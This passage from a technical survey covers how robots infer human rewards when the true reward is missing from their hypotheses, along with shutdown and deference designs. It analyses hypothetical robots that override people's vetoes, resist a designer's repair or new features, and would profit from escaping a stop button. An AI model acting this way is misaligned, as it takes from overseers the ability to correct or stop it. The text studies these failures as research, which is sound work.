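An engineer could rule out the last explanation by inspecting the sensor. The choices themselves aren't evidence against the second, though most people would dismiss it as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some account of how the person plans. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity.

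They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. One of the simplest explanations of any behaviour is that the person values nothing and just behaves that way. Another explanation reverses both the reward and the planning, as the second repair does, and is about as simple as the original. An observer therefore needs assumptions, not drawn from behaviour alone, about what people value or how they err. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

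Tasks with known rewards can supply some of the missing information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting people's behaviour on such tasks to learn how behaviour relates to reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that also relied on a known reward. A server presumably wants to win the game, so researchers could use where servers aimed to infer what they believed about their chances.

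The cup robot's designer could ask the person to carry cups by the lowest path for an afternoon. If the person did so about as reliably as the model of their choices predicts, that model would look sound, and the designer would have more reason to suspect the reward or the sensors. This test assumes that people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own, which their ordinary behaviour can't confirm.

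## Estimating how well any hypothesis explains the person

The robot can also measure misfit as part of its ordinary learning, so nobody has to remember to run a separate predictive check. It does this by estimating the rationality parameter β from the person's choices instead of assuming a value. If the person's true reward is missing from the list, their choices usually look erratic under every reward on the list, so the estimate of β is low for all of them. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues used low estimates as a warning sign for robots that people correct by hand. In 2020, they extended the method to demonstrations and gave it a general form.

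### Inferring β together with the reward

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which assigns a probability to every combination of reward weights θ and rationality β. After each choice c, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) = P(c | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(c | θ′, β′) · b(θ′, β′).

P(c | θ, β) is the Boltzmann formula, and the sum runs over all the combinations.

Choices alone don't determine both β and the size of the weights, because doubling the weights and halving β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The cup robot's hypotheses have a weight of 2 and β = 1, but they would make the same predictions with a weight of 1 and β = 2. Bobu and colleagues therefore allow only weight vectors of length 1, so that β alone sets the scale and the robot can compare β across hypotheses.

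The robot raises a flag if

most probable β given θ < ε, for every θ in the hypothesis space.

No single threshold ε suits every task, so Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with the help of a few simulated demonstrations.

Estimating β also slows the robot's learning of a wrong reward before it flags a problem. At β = 0, the predicted choices are the same under every reward, so a choice that only β = 0 can explain is not evidence for one reward over another, and the robot's belief about θ does not change.

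### The cup robot with a free β

Suppose the cup robot gives its two hypotheses a weight of 1 each and starts with a flat prior over β. The person takes the low path in only 57.6% of choices, so the estimate of β under the low-path hypothesis settles at about 0.31. It would settle at 2 if the person liked low paths as much as that hypothesis originally assumed. Under the fast-path hypothesis, the estimate is zero, the lowest possible value, because the person takes the fast path less than half the time.

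With a threshold of 1, the robot would raise the flag after 20 choices in 91% of runs. If the low-path hypothesis were true, it would do so in 2.5% of runs. With two options per choice, the flag is equivalent to the log-loss check, because both depend only on how many choices contradict the favoured hypothesis.

If the robot has no flag rule and keeps updating, its average log loss falls to 0.682, slightly better than a coin toss. The person now appears to choose almost at random, with a slight preference for low paths. The robot becomes sure of this too, but more slowly. The table shows a typical run, in which exactly 57.6% of the choices are low.

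| Choices seen | Odds for low-path with β fixed | Odds for low-path with β estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 50 | 4 million to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 200 | over 10^26 to 1 | about 60 to 1 |
| 1,000 | over 10^132 to 1 | over a million to 1 |

As with continuous weights, the robot infers a weaker preference but still takes the low path every time.

### Demonstrations from twelve people

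Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot compared 19 combinations of weights on three features (the efficiency of the motion, the cup's closeness to the table and its distance from the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The Boltzmann formula's denominator covers every possible trajectory, so the researchers approximated it with a sample of 1,500. They told people what to prioritise, so they knew whether the robot could represent that priority.

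In the first case, people kept the cup away from the laptop, a preference the robot could represent. Under the correct weights, ten of the 12 demonstrations had a high β. For one clean demonstration, the most probable β was about 100, the highest value available. For all 12 together, it was only about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot was still more certain of the correct weights after all 12 demonstrations than after a single one.

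In the second case, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. Its belief was spread almost evenly over the 19 combinations but concentrated on the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations concentrated it further on those values.

The third case had the same instruction but a different starting position. Some people's paths also happened to stay away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people cut straight past the laptop, and their paths produced a low β. When the researchers pooled all 12, β was lower than in the well-explained case, but the robot's belief leaned towards the laptop hypothesis.

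A cup robot that has seen only situation A is like the robot that saw one of the first group's paths. It estimates β at 2 under the low-path hypothesis, so it has no reason to report a problem. The pooled result resembles the first rows of the table above, where mixed evidence keeps β low but the belief has already begun to favor one hypothesis. Twelve demonstrations are too few to show whether the belief in the second case would have stayed spread out. If any known feature were even weakly correlated with distance from the body, more data would probably have concentrated the belief.

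The last case produced the opposite error. People had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot could represent. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path by its measure was to lower the cup immediately and then move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and left several combinations of weights plausible, but from all 12 demonstrations together the robot identified the right combination, with a reasonably high β.

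### A faster estimate for physical corrections

Inferring β and continuous weights together is too slow while a person is pushing on a moving robot arm, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from the effort the person seems to have wasted, then use that estimate to decide how much to learn from the push.

A push u changes the arm's planned path, and with it the features the robot knows about. The robot works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed those features by the same amount. It then estimates

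β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind effort. The formula comes from the Boltzmann model. If the person had already decided how to change the features, the log-probability of their push would be −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β plus a constant, and this β̂ maximises it.

For example, suppose height is the only feature the robot can represent, k is 7 and λ is 1. A downward push of size 1 would have been enough to lower the arm as far as it moved. If the person's push had size 1.1, the wasted effort is 0.21 and β̂ is about 17. If they pushed mostly sideways with size 3, the wasted effort is 8 and β̂ is 0.44, so they were probably trying to change something other than height.

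The robot then converts β̂ into a probability g that one of its features explains the correction, also taking into account how the features changed. It scales its update by that probability:

new weights = old weights + α · g · (features after the push − features before).

Here α is a learning rate. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign.) If g is 1, this is the standard update, which treats every correction as meaningful. If g is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

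To find out how β̂ differs between explained and unexplained corrections, the researchers recorded single pushes from another 12 people. Each push was meant to change the cup's height, its distance from the person or its tilt. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot knew only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person meant to change (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences the people didn't have.

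This calibration is limited because the researchers could produce unexplained corrections only by hiding features they already knew about. Designers can't record examples of people correcting for a feature the designers never thought of, and those corrections might not waste as much effort as the ones used for calibration.

### Corrections with fixed and estimated β

In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a fixed β learns a false preference. Its reward model includes only distance from the table, but a person keeps correcting the arm because they want the mug upright. The robot interprets each correction as a preference about distance. It gives distance a weight the person never intended, and its path starts to oscillate. When the robot estimates β instead, β̂ is low from the first correction, the weight changes much less and the path stays smooth. The robot still can't learn to keep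 the mug upright, because it has no feature for tilt.

A user study tested both methods on four tasks with 12 people who had never used the robot. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature it needed to interpret the correction in only one task of each pair. In the other, the researchers told participants to undo any unwanted changes this caused. Everyone tried both methods without knowing how they worked. Before each task, participants saw the path they were to teach, so that personal taste would not affect the results.

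The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the ideal path and the one the robot took. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower if it estimated β (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, so estimating β did no detectable harm.

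In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). But there was no significant difference in how well they thought the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. These results fit the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

### When a missing reward looks like noise

According to Bobu and colleagues, their method's biggest limitation is that it can mistake a missing reward for slight noise. This happens in the cup example if situation A makes up 90% of the choices instead of 60%. The person then takes the low path 80% of the time, and the estimate of β under the low-path hypothesis is 1.42, which is above the threshold of 1, so the robot doesn't flag a problem. To the robot, the person seems only a little less careful than expected, and it still takes the wrong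 path in B.

Raising the threshold to 1.5 would catch this case, but it would also flag more people who like low paths and choose a little carelessly. The method cannot tell the two cases apart, because a low β can mean either that a person chooses carelessly or that the Boltzmann formula describes them badly. The threshold is in effect an assumption about how reliable people are, which the designer has to make before seeing the data.

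### Two uses of apparent unreliability

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a low β is a reason to override the person rather than an alarm, because a robot has less reason to wait for someone who seems unreliable. Milli and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a robot that learns the true weights gains more from acting on its own judgement the less rational the person is. In their simulations, a less rational person also delays that gain, because their orders are weaker evidence.

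The cup example shows why this is dangerous. At least three explanations predict that the person will take the low path in 57.6% of choices, but they make different predictions about what happens if the robot takes the low path every time instead of letting the person carry the cup.

| Explanation | Weight | β | Effect on the person, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes low paths a lot, chooses carelessly | 2 on lowness | 0.15 | gains 0.85 |
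| Likes low paths a little, chooses reliably | 0.31 on lowness | 1 | gains 0.13 |
| Wants the cup far away, chooses reliably | 2 on distance | 1 | loses 0.56 |

The third explanation is true, but the robot can represent only the first two, and under both, taking over helps the person. The robot can't tell those two apart because it measures only the product of β and the weight. Fixing the length of the weights makes values of β comparable, but it also makes the robot attribute weak evidence to carelessness. In this example, with the weight held at 2, taking over looks most valuable under that explanation.

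The same thing happens to the person's verdicts. Suppose the robot proposes the low path in every task and the person's verdict is right 99% of the time. They approve nearly every proposal in A and veto nearly every one in B, so 59.8% of their verdicts are approvals and 40.2% are vetoes. Under the low-path hypothesis, every veto is a mistake, so a robot that estimated the person's reliability from this record would conclude that they are wrong 40% of the time. It would then override them at odds of 1.5 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and a veto would lower its log-odds by 0.4 nats instead of 4.6.

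When the true reward is missing from the robot's hypotheses, an accurate person looks unreliable, so the robot has no incentive to wait for them. A robot that estimates β without a flag rule can therefore defer less than one that assumes a high β.

The flag rule works only because it doesn't depend on the robot's expected reward. A robot that maximised expected reward under its joint belief would not stop, because that belief gives the third explanation a probability of zero. A designer can weigh the explanations differently. Handing the cup back would be worthwhile if the chance of a missing reward were above 60% when the only alternative is the careless person, or above 19% when it is the person with a weak preference.

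A low β protects the person only if the robot responds by asking, stopping or giving up control. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while a robot doing a task close to someone may be right to discard corrections it can't explain and carry on. Discarding a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from it, but can still harm the person. If someone pushes the cup away from their body and the robot discards the push, it returns to its original path and the cup passes close to them again.

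### Giving control back

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses their goal and helps them reach it. For each goal on its list, the robot estimates β̂ from how much worse the person's path so far is than the best path to that goal, adjusted for elapsed time. The person's share of the control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β̂, using the β̂ of the most probable goal, so they keep full control as long as that β̂ is at most 1. If β̂ is below a threshold for every goal on the list, the robot requests demonstrations and adds a new goal.

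The researchers compared this rule with one based on the robot's belief, using the best path to a goal the robot didn't know. The belief in one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1, because that goal fitted slightly better than the other. A robot that shared control according to its belief would have taken full control. Over the same path, β̂ for both goals stayed low enough to leave the person in full control.

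Eleven people then tried the system by steering a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard. They moved the arm to a goal known to the robot, moved it to an unknown goal, and poured from a cup, which was also an unknown task. The comparison method took more control as the arm approached the goal it had inferred. The two methods did about equally well with the known goal. In the unknown tasks, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) with the β̂ method than with the comparison method, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of each unknown task, the robot could help with them too, and people needed less effort than without help.

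The comparison method did better on one measure, the efficiency of movement in the pouring task, apparently because it pulled people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. A robot that judged its success by smooth movement would have missed this failure.

Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy operator with a known goal can look like someone with a new goal. If the robot makes this mistake, the operator only loses some help. If the robot instead took over from operators who seemed clumsy, it could mistake someone with a new goal for a clumsy operator and leave them fighting it for control.

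*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a related method, also uses a threshold on β̂. The robot updates its weights as usual when β̂ is above the threshold, but stops updating them and learns a new feature when β̂ is below it.

### One β for each feature

More recent work uses a separate β for each feature, because people may attend carefully to one aspect of a task and neglect another. In the method that Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

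exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i, θᵢ is its weight and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ predicts the demonstrations equally well. Once the person has given new demonstrations that attend to a neglected feature, the robot analyses them with a high β for that feature and a low one for the others. In the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

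The researchers tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Participants gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's current behaviour, but it improved by 0.021 when the robot had first named the neglected feature. On this scale, 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. The improvement is small, and it depended on assigning the right values of β. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, even those that followed the robot's explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017.

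In a follow-up from October 2026, Merker and colleagues had the robot ask people to compare two paths instead. Across 20 simulated set-ups, their method beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. People also reported much less physical effort than an earlier group who guided the arm by hand, with an average score of 3.8 compared with 31.7.

If the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, however, it discards a good estimate of that feature's weight and does worse until new answers replace the estimate. In simulations with one neglected feature, questions that drew attention to it improved the learned reward for the first few questions and then made it worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

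Both methods have the robot ask when the person seems careless, which is the safe response, but the cup robot could ask only for demonstrations that attend to height and speed. The person cares about neither and might just carry the cup as before. The robot would then assign a high β to height and speed in the new demonstrations, and would again treat choices about distance as careful evidence about those features. Merker and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot first asks whether the uncertain features matter at all. If the person honestly answered "no" for both, that would show that the robot's list of features can't explain why they prefer one path to another.

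## Designs that allow for a reward the agent cannot represent

A robot that detects that none of its hypotheses explains the person's behavior still needs a better response than continuing as before. Its designers can start it with a longer list of possible rewards or let it add to the list. They can also change how it updates its beliefs or acts on them, or make it defer to the person regardless of what it believes.

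### Larger hypothesis spaces

The most ambitious design includes every reward a computer program can calculate. A universal prior gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit, so every computable reward starts above zero. Such a prior needs little extra data. If the shortest program for the distance reward were 100 bits long, the reward would start at most 69 nats behind the low-path hypothesis. It gains 0.609 nats on that hypothesis per choice, so it would typically catch up within about 114 choices.

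Nobody can compute the exact posterior. There are about 10^30 programs of that length, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Some also never finish running, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Real systems therefore have to use a much smaller space, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

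Neural networks offer a compromise, because they can learn a reward directly from raw data such as the positions of joints and objects. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, note that many such rewards fit the same demonstrations. If someone shows a robot once how to keep a cup away from a laptop, the robot might conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. It needs a lot of varied data to tell these explanations apart. Language models can also suggest hypotheses. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) infers goals from conversation because earlier assistance games couldn't represent open-ended, changing preferences.

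The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained can handle over 10^400 possible goals because it never lists them. A neural network uses the player's behavior to predict how likely each type of block is to belong at each location in the grid. A search procedure then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next action. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

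The assistant had never seen the test houses, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and the network can represent all of them. None of the main experiments gave the player a goal that the network cannot represent, such as putting the roof on without help.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* removes the assistant's need for a prior by showing it the reward after every round. The person's preference can change between rounds but always comes from a finite set, so this work doesn't consider preferences outside the set either. However, the assistant never has to represent the set, because it only learns which responses to the person's actions earn the most reward. The paper proves that the pair's reward approaches at least 63% of what the best joint strategy would earn and that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm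 can guarantee more. A cup robot of this kind could learn to follow the person's signals without any concept of distance, but only if it received an accurate score for every task.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues' method only made a robot learn less from corrections its features couldn't explain, though they wrote that the robot should ideally identify the missing features too. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* has the robot ask a person for help identifying them when its estimate of β is low. The person responds with feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves it away.

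The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker throughout the movement, so it can compare any two points on a trace. In the experiments, the average trace had 39 points, which gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns a function that fits these comparisons. The robot adds this function to its features with a weight of zero, then goes back to the correction it couldn't explain and updates its weights.

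The researchers tested this on three tasks, each with one feature missing, using data that an expert recorded on a real robot arm. In one task the missing feature was distance from a person, the same feature the cup robot lacks. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. It also improved steadily with more traces, but the network's reward didn't reliably improve with more demonstrations.

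Twelve people who were new to the method then taught a simulated arm three features, with ten traces for each. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. The paper leaves open whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they might when they correct a robot on impulse. It also notes that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

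Bobu and colleagues later extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended version still usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

If the cup robot learned the distance feature after 200 choices, it could reanalyze its records and find the true reward about 122 nats ahead of the low-path hypothesis. It would need to have recorded where the person was, because it can build a feature only from quantities it measures. It would also need to request a trace, and in the earlier case where A makes up 90% of choices, its estimate of β stays too high for it to do so.

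The robot in these experiments asks because it follows a fixed rule. If the cup robot chose its actions by expected reward instead, and was nearly certain of its reward, it would resist the new feature just as it would resist its designer's repair.

### Caution about untested features

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward but overlooks something. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava the first time it encounters it.

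Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. It assumes that the probability of her writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β · true reward she expects from the resulting behaviour in training).

Training contained no lava, so any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about that penalty as it was under its prior.

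Uncertainty alone wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava, because maximising expected reward amounts to using the average of the possible rewards, and lava might look harmless under that average. Instead, the robot draws a sample of rewards from its posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. In the simplest tests, it reliably avoided lava.

This works because the robot can represent a reward that penalises lava. In the simplest tests, the robot had a feature for lava. In a harder version it had no such feature, but lava changed its 50 raw sensor readings, so some weights on those readings would penalise lava indirectly. The robot still avoided lava well when it used the raw readings, but it did worse when a classifier first labelled everything as dirt, grass or target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't be expected to work unless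 the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Their example is a robot that describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values, which a linear reward probably couldn't combine into the right preferences.

Suppose the cup robot has to choose between two paths that are equally low and equally fast, but one passes close to the person's face. Every weighting of lowness and speed gives the two paths the same score, so the robot can't distinguish them even by comparing their worst cases. The method would help if the robot had a distance feature but had seen only situation A, because the robot would still be unsure which of the two features mattered.

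Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of the baseline against which each reward is measured. If the designer sets the value of staying put at zero under every reward, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In the paper's tests, giving the average features of the training behaviour a value of zero worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The paper suggests that the right baseline will depend on the situation, and that a robot should ask the designer when it is unsure.

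### A hypothesis for "none of these"

A designer can also add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed rewards is right. The version considered earlier treats each choice as a coin toss. With a prior of one in a thousand and the original mix of situations, it becomes more probable than the low-path hypothesis after about 22 choices.

But the coin-toss version works only if the wrong reward predicts worse than chance. If A makes up more than about 78% of the choices, the low-path hypothesis predicts better than a coin toss, and the catch-all's probability falls toward zero. The robot then takes the wrong path in every B task with no sign of trouble.

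A more flexible catch-all could learn how often the person takes each path in each layout of the room, without assuming any reward. If the robot can recognise the layouts, this version overtakes the low-path hypothesis after about 13 choices. With enough data from both situations, it also wins when A is much more common. But it eventually beats good hypotheses too. After about 7,000 choices, it would typically overtake even the earlier distance hypothesis with a weight of 2.2 instead of 2.

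The robot also has to know what to do if the catch-all is true, because predicting the person's choices doesn't determine which actions are good for them. Suppose the designer gives every action a value of zero under the catch-all, and the catch-all reaches a probability of 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is on the low-path hypothesis, under which the low path is still better by 2, so the robot expects the low path to be better by 0.002 and takes it. The robot also becomes less willing to ask. However it divides that 0.1% between its two rewards, the question about low and fast paths is worth at most 0.001 to it, far less than the 0.05 it loses by asking.

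The designer could instead guess how much harm the robot would do if it took over the carrying while the catch-all was true. At the original mix of tasks, the real harm is 0.56 per task. Under the low-path hypothesis, the robot expects to save the person 0.24, so with the right guess it would hand the cup back once the catch-all's probability passed 30%. If the designer guessed a tenth of the real harm, the threshold would be 81%. The designer would have to make this guess for a reward that nobody has thought of.

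The designer can avoid that estimate by deciding in advance what the robot should do when its hypotheses fail. The test from Milli and colleagues, which makes a robot obey permanently if its model can't explain the first orders, works like a catch-all with an instruction attached, as does the rule that makes a robot ask for feature traces.

### Tempered updating

Some statisticians respond to misspecification by making each observation count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, known as the learning rate:

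posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the robot never learns anything. The log-odds become

prior log-odds + η · Σ ln [P(cᵢ | r₁) / P(cᵢ | r₂)].

The drift is now η times the difference between the two KL divergences. A fixed η therefore slows the drift without changing its direction, so the belief still settles on the nearest hypothesis. Jewson notes that, in general, multiplying a loss by a constant changes the posterior's spread but not the parameter it converges to.

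| | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds for low-path after 200 choices | 61 | 6.1 |
| Lead at which the robot stops asking | 2 | 19 |
| Average number of choices before it stops asking | 4 | 124 |
| Runs in which it stops because it favours low-path | 65% | 99.7% |
| Lead at which it overrides the person | 3 | 23 |

With η = 0.1, the robot keeps asking for much longer, which is useful if someone is watching. But it is also much more likely to end up with the low-path belief, because luck has less influence over a long run. Each veto also counts for a tenth as much, so reversing the average belief after 200 choices still takes 14 vetoes in a row. One improvement is that the robot starts waiting for the person's verdict after four of these vetoes instead of 13.

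The best-known version, SafeBayes, sets η from the data by checking how well each value would have predicted the observations in sequence. Grünwald and van Ommen tested it on the regression problem in which ordinary updating favours complicated curves over the correct flat line. SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary updating. But it helped there by moving the belief to the nearest hypothesis, which the cup robot reaches anyway. SafeBayes sets a small η only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so it would usually leave the cup robot's updating almost unchanged.

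*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) studies powers η that depend on n, the number of observations. The posterior's variance is roughly proportional to 1/(ηn), so if η falls as fast as 1/n, the posterior never narrows to a point.

The experiments include a case where the outcome depends on three inputs but the model omits the most important one. In that case, Bayesian cross-validation, a common way of tuning η, produced values that fell roughly as 1/n. SafeBayes produced values that approached a constant, whether or not the input was missing.

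With η = 10/n, the cup robot's odds for the low-path hypothesis would level off at about 21 to 1. These odds are too low for it to stop asking questions or to override the person, so it would keep deferring, and the person would have to answer questions about height and speed indefinitely. The robot would still take the low path whenever it acted alone. If the designer fixed η = 10/n in advance, a robot with a complete list would also never become sure. Tuning η from the data could avoid that, but only if the misfit shows in the data.

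Replacing log loss with another measure of fit can let a close substitute for the true reward win, if the list of hypotheses contains one. Jewson describes updates that use other losses, including the share of choices a hypothesis gets wrong. With the cup robot's original list, the low-path hypothesis still wins under this loss, because it gets 42.4% of choices wrong and the fast-path hypothesis gets 57.6% wrong. If the list also included the earlier distance hypothesis with a weight of 10, that hypothesis would lose to the low-path one under log loss. But it gets only 11.9% of choices wrong, so it would win under the new loss, and the robot would take the far path every time.

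### Deference that doesn't depend on the reward

Carey's proposed small, separate shutdown module has to meet three requirements, even if the reward, the prior or the set of available actions is wrong. The module must be able to override the system's actions. The system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it.

Engineers can meet the first requirement with an ordinary stop button. The second is harder, because a cup robot that is certain of the low-path hypothesis would expect to gain from a route where nobody can reach the button. If the robot were made exactly indifferent to shutdown, its reward wouldn't determine what it does. Having it defer whenever it is indifferent would make it defer at every point where it could be shut down, which removes the benefit of letting it act alone. Carey thinks a system that meets all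 three requirements is feasible, but doesn't construct one.

Nayebi meets similar requirements by giving an agent five separate objectives:

1. Wait for the person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that permanently close off other options.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. The first objective scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down without being asked. The task reward can be anything between −B and B.

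For the cup robot, B is 2. If every irreversible action receives the full penalty, weights of 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet the conditions. The robot loses 22 on the first objective if it acts without approval, and it could gain at most 21 on the third, fourth and fifth together, so it waits even if it is certain that the low path is best and that the person is wrong. This holds for any task reward that stays within its bounds, so a missing feature doesn't weaken the robot's reason to wait.

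The robot would still propose the near path in every B task and the person would have to veto it, but the person would lose far less than with the original robot. Under the theorem, the agent waits no matter how rational the person is, but the person is guaranteed to benefit only if they stop the agent whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, so asking doesn't protect someone who fails to notice that a plan is harmful.

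An agent that always waits can also fail to use what it knows, as in the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues. Telling the person the type of code would solve that problem, but Nayebi's third objective only requires the agent to avoid false statements, not to volunteer information.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and learn their objectives imperfectly, but this version is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed the most that future rewards could add. Given the order of the weights, that is possible only if the discount factor is below 0.1, so that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure then grows more than tenfold with each added step, so it is informative only over very few steps or with tiny errors. The separate guarantee that the person benefits is informative only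 if the agent's worst expected task reward while behaving safely is at least B, the most that any single step can yield.

The design also depends on measuring the first four objectives accurately. Nayebi suggests ways to do this for language models, but says that the measures of honesty and impact still need to scale from chats to agents that use tools for hours. Someone could also tamper with the objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, but checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

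In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) reduce the burden of constant requests by letting an agent learn from experience when to ask for approval, instead of relying on its prior uncertainty about what the person wants.
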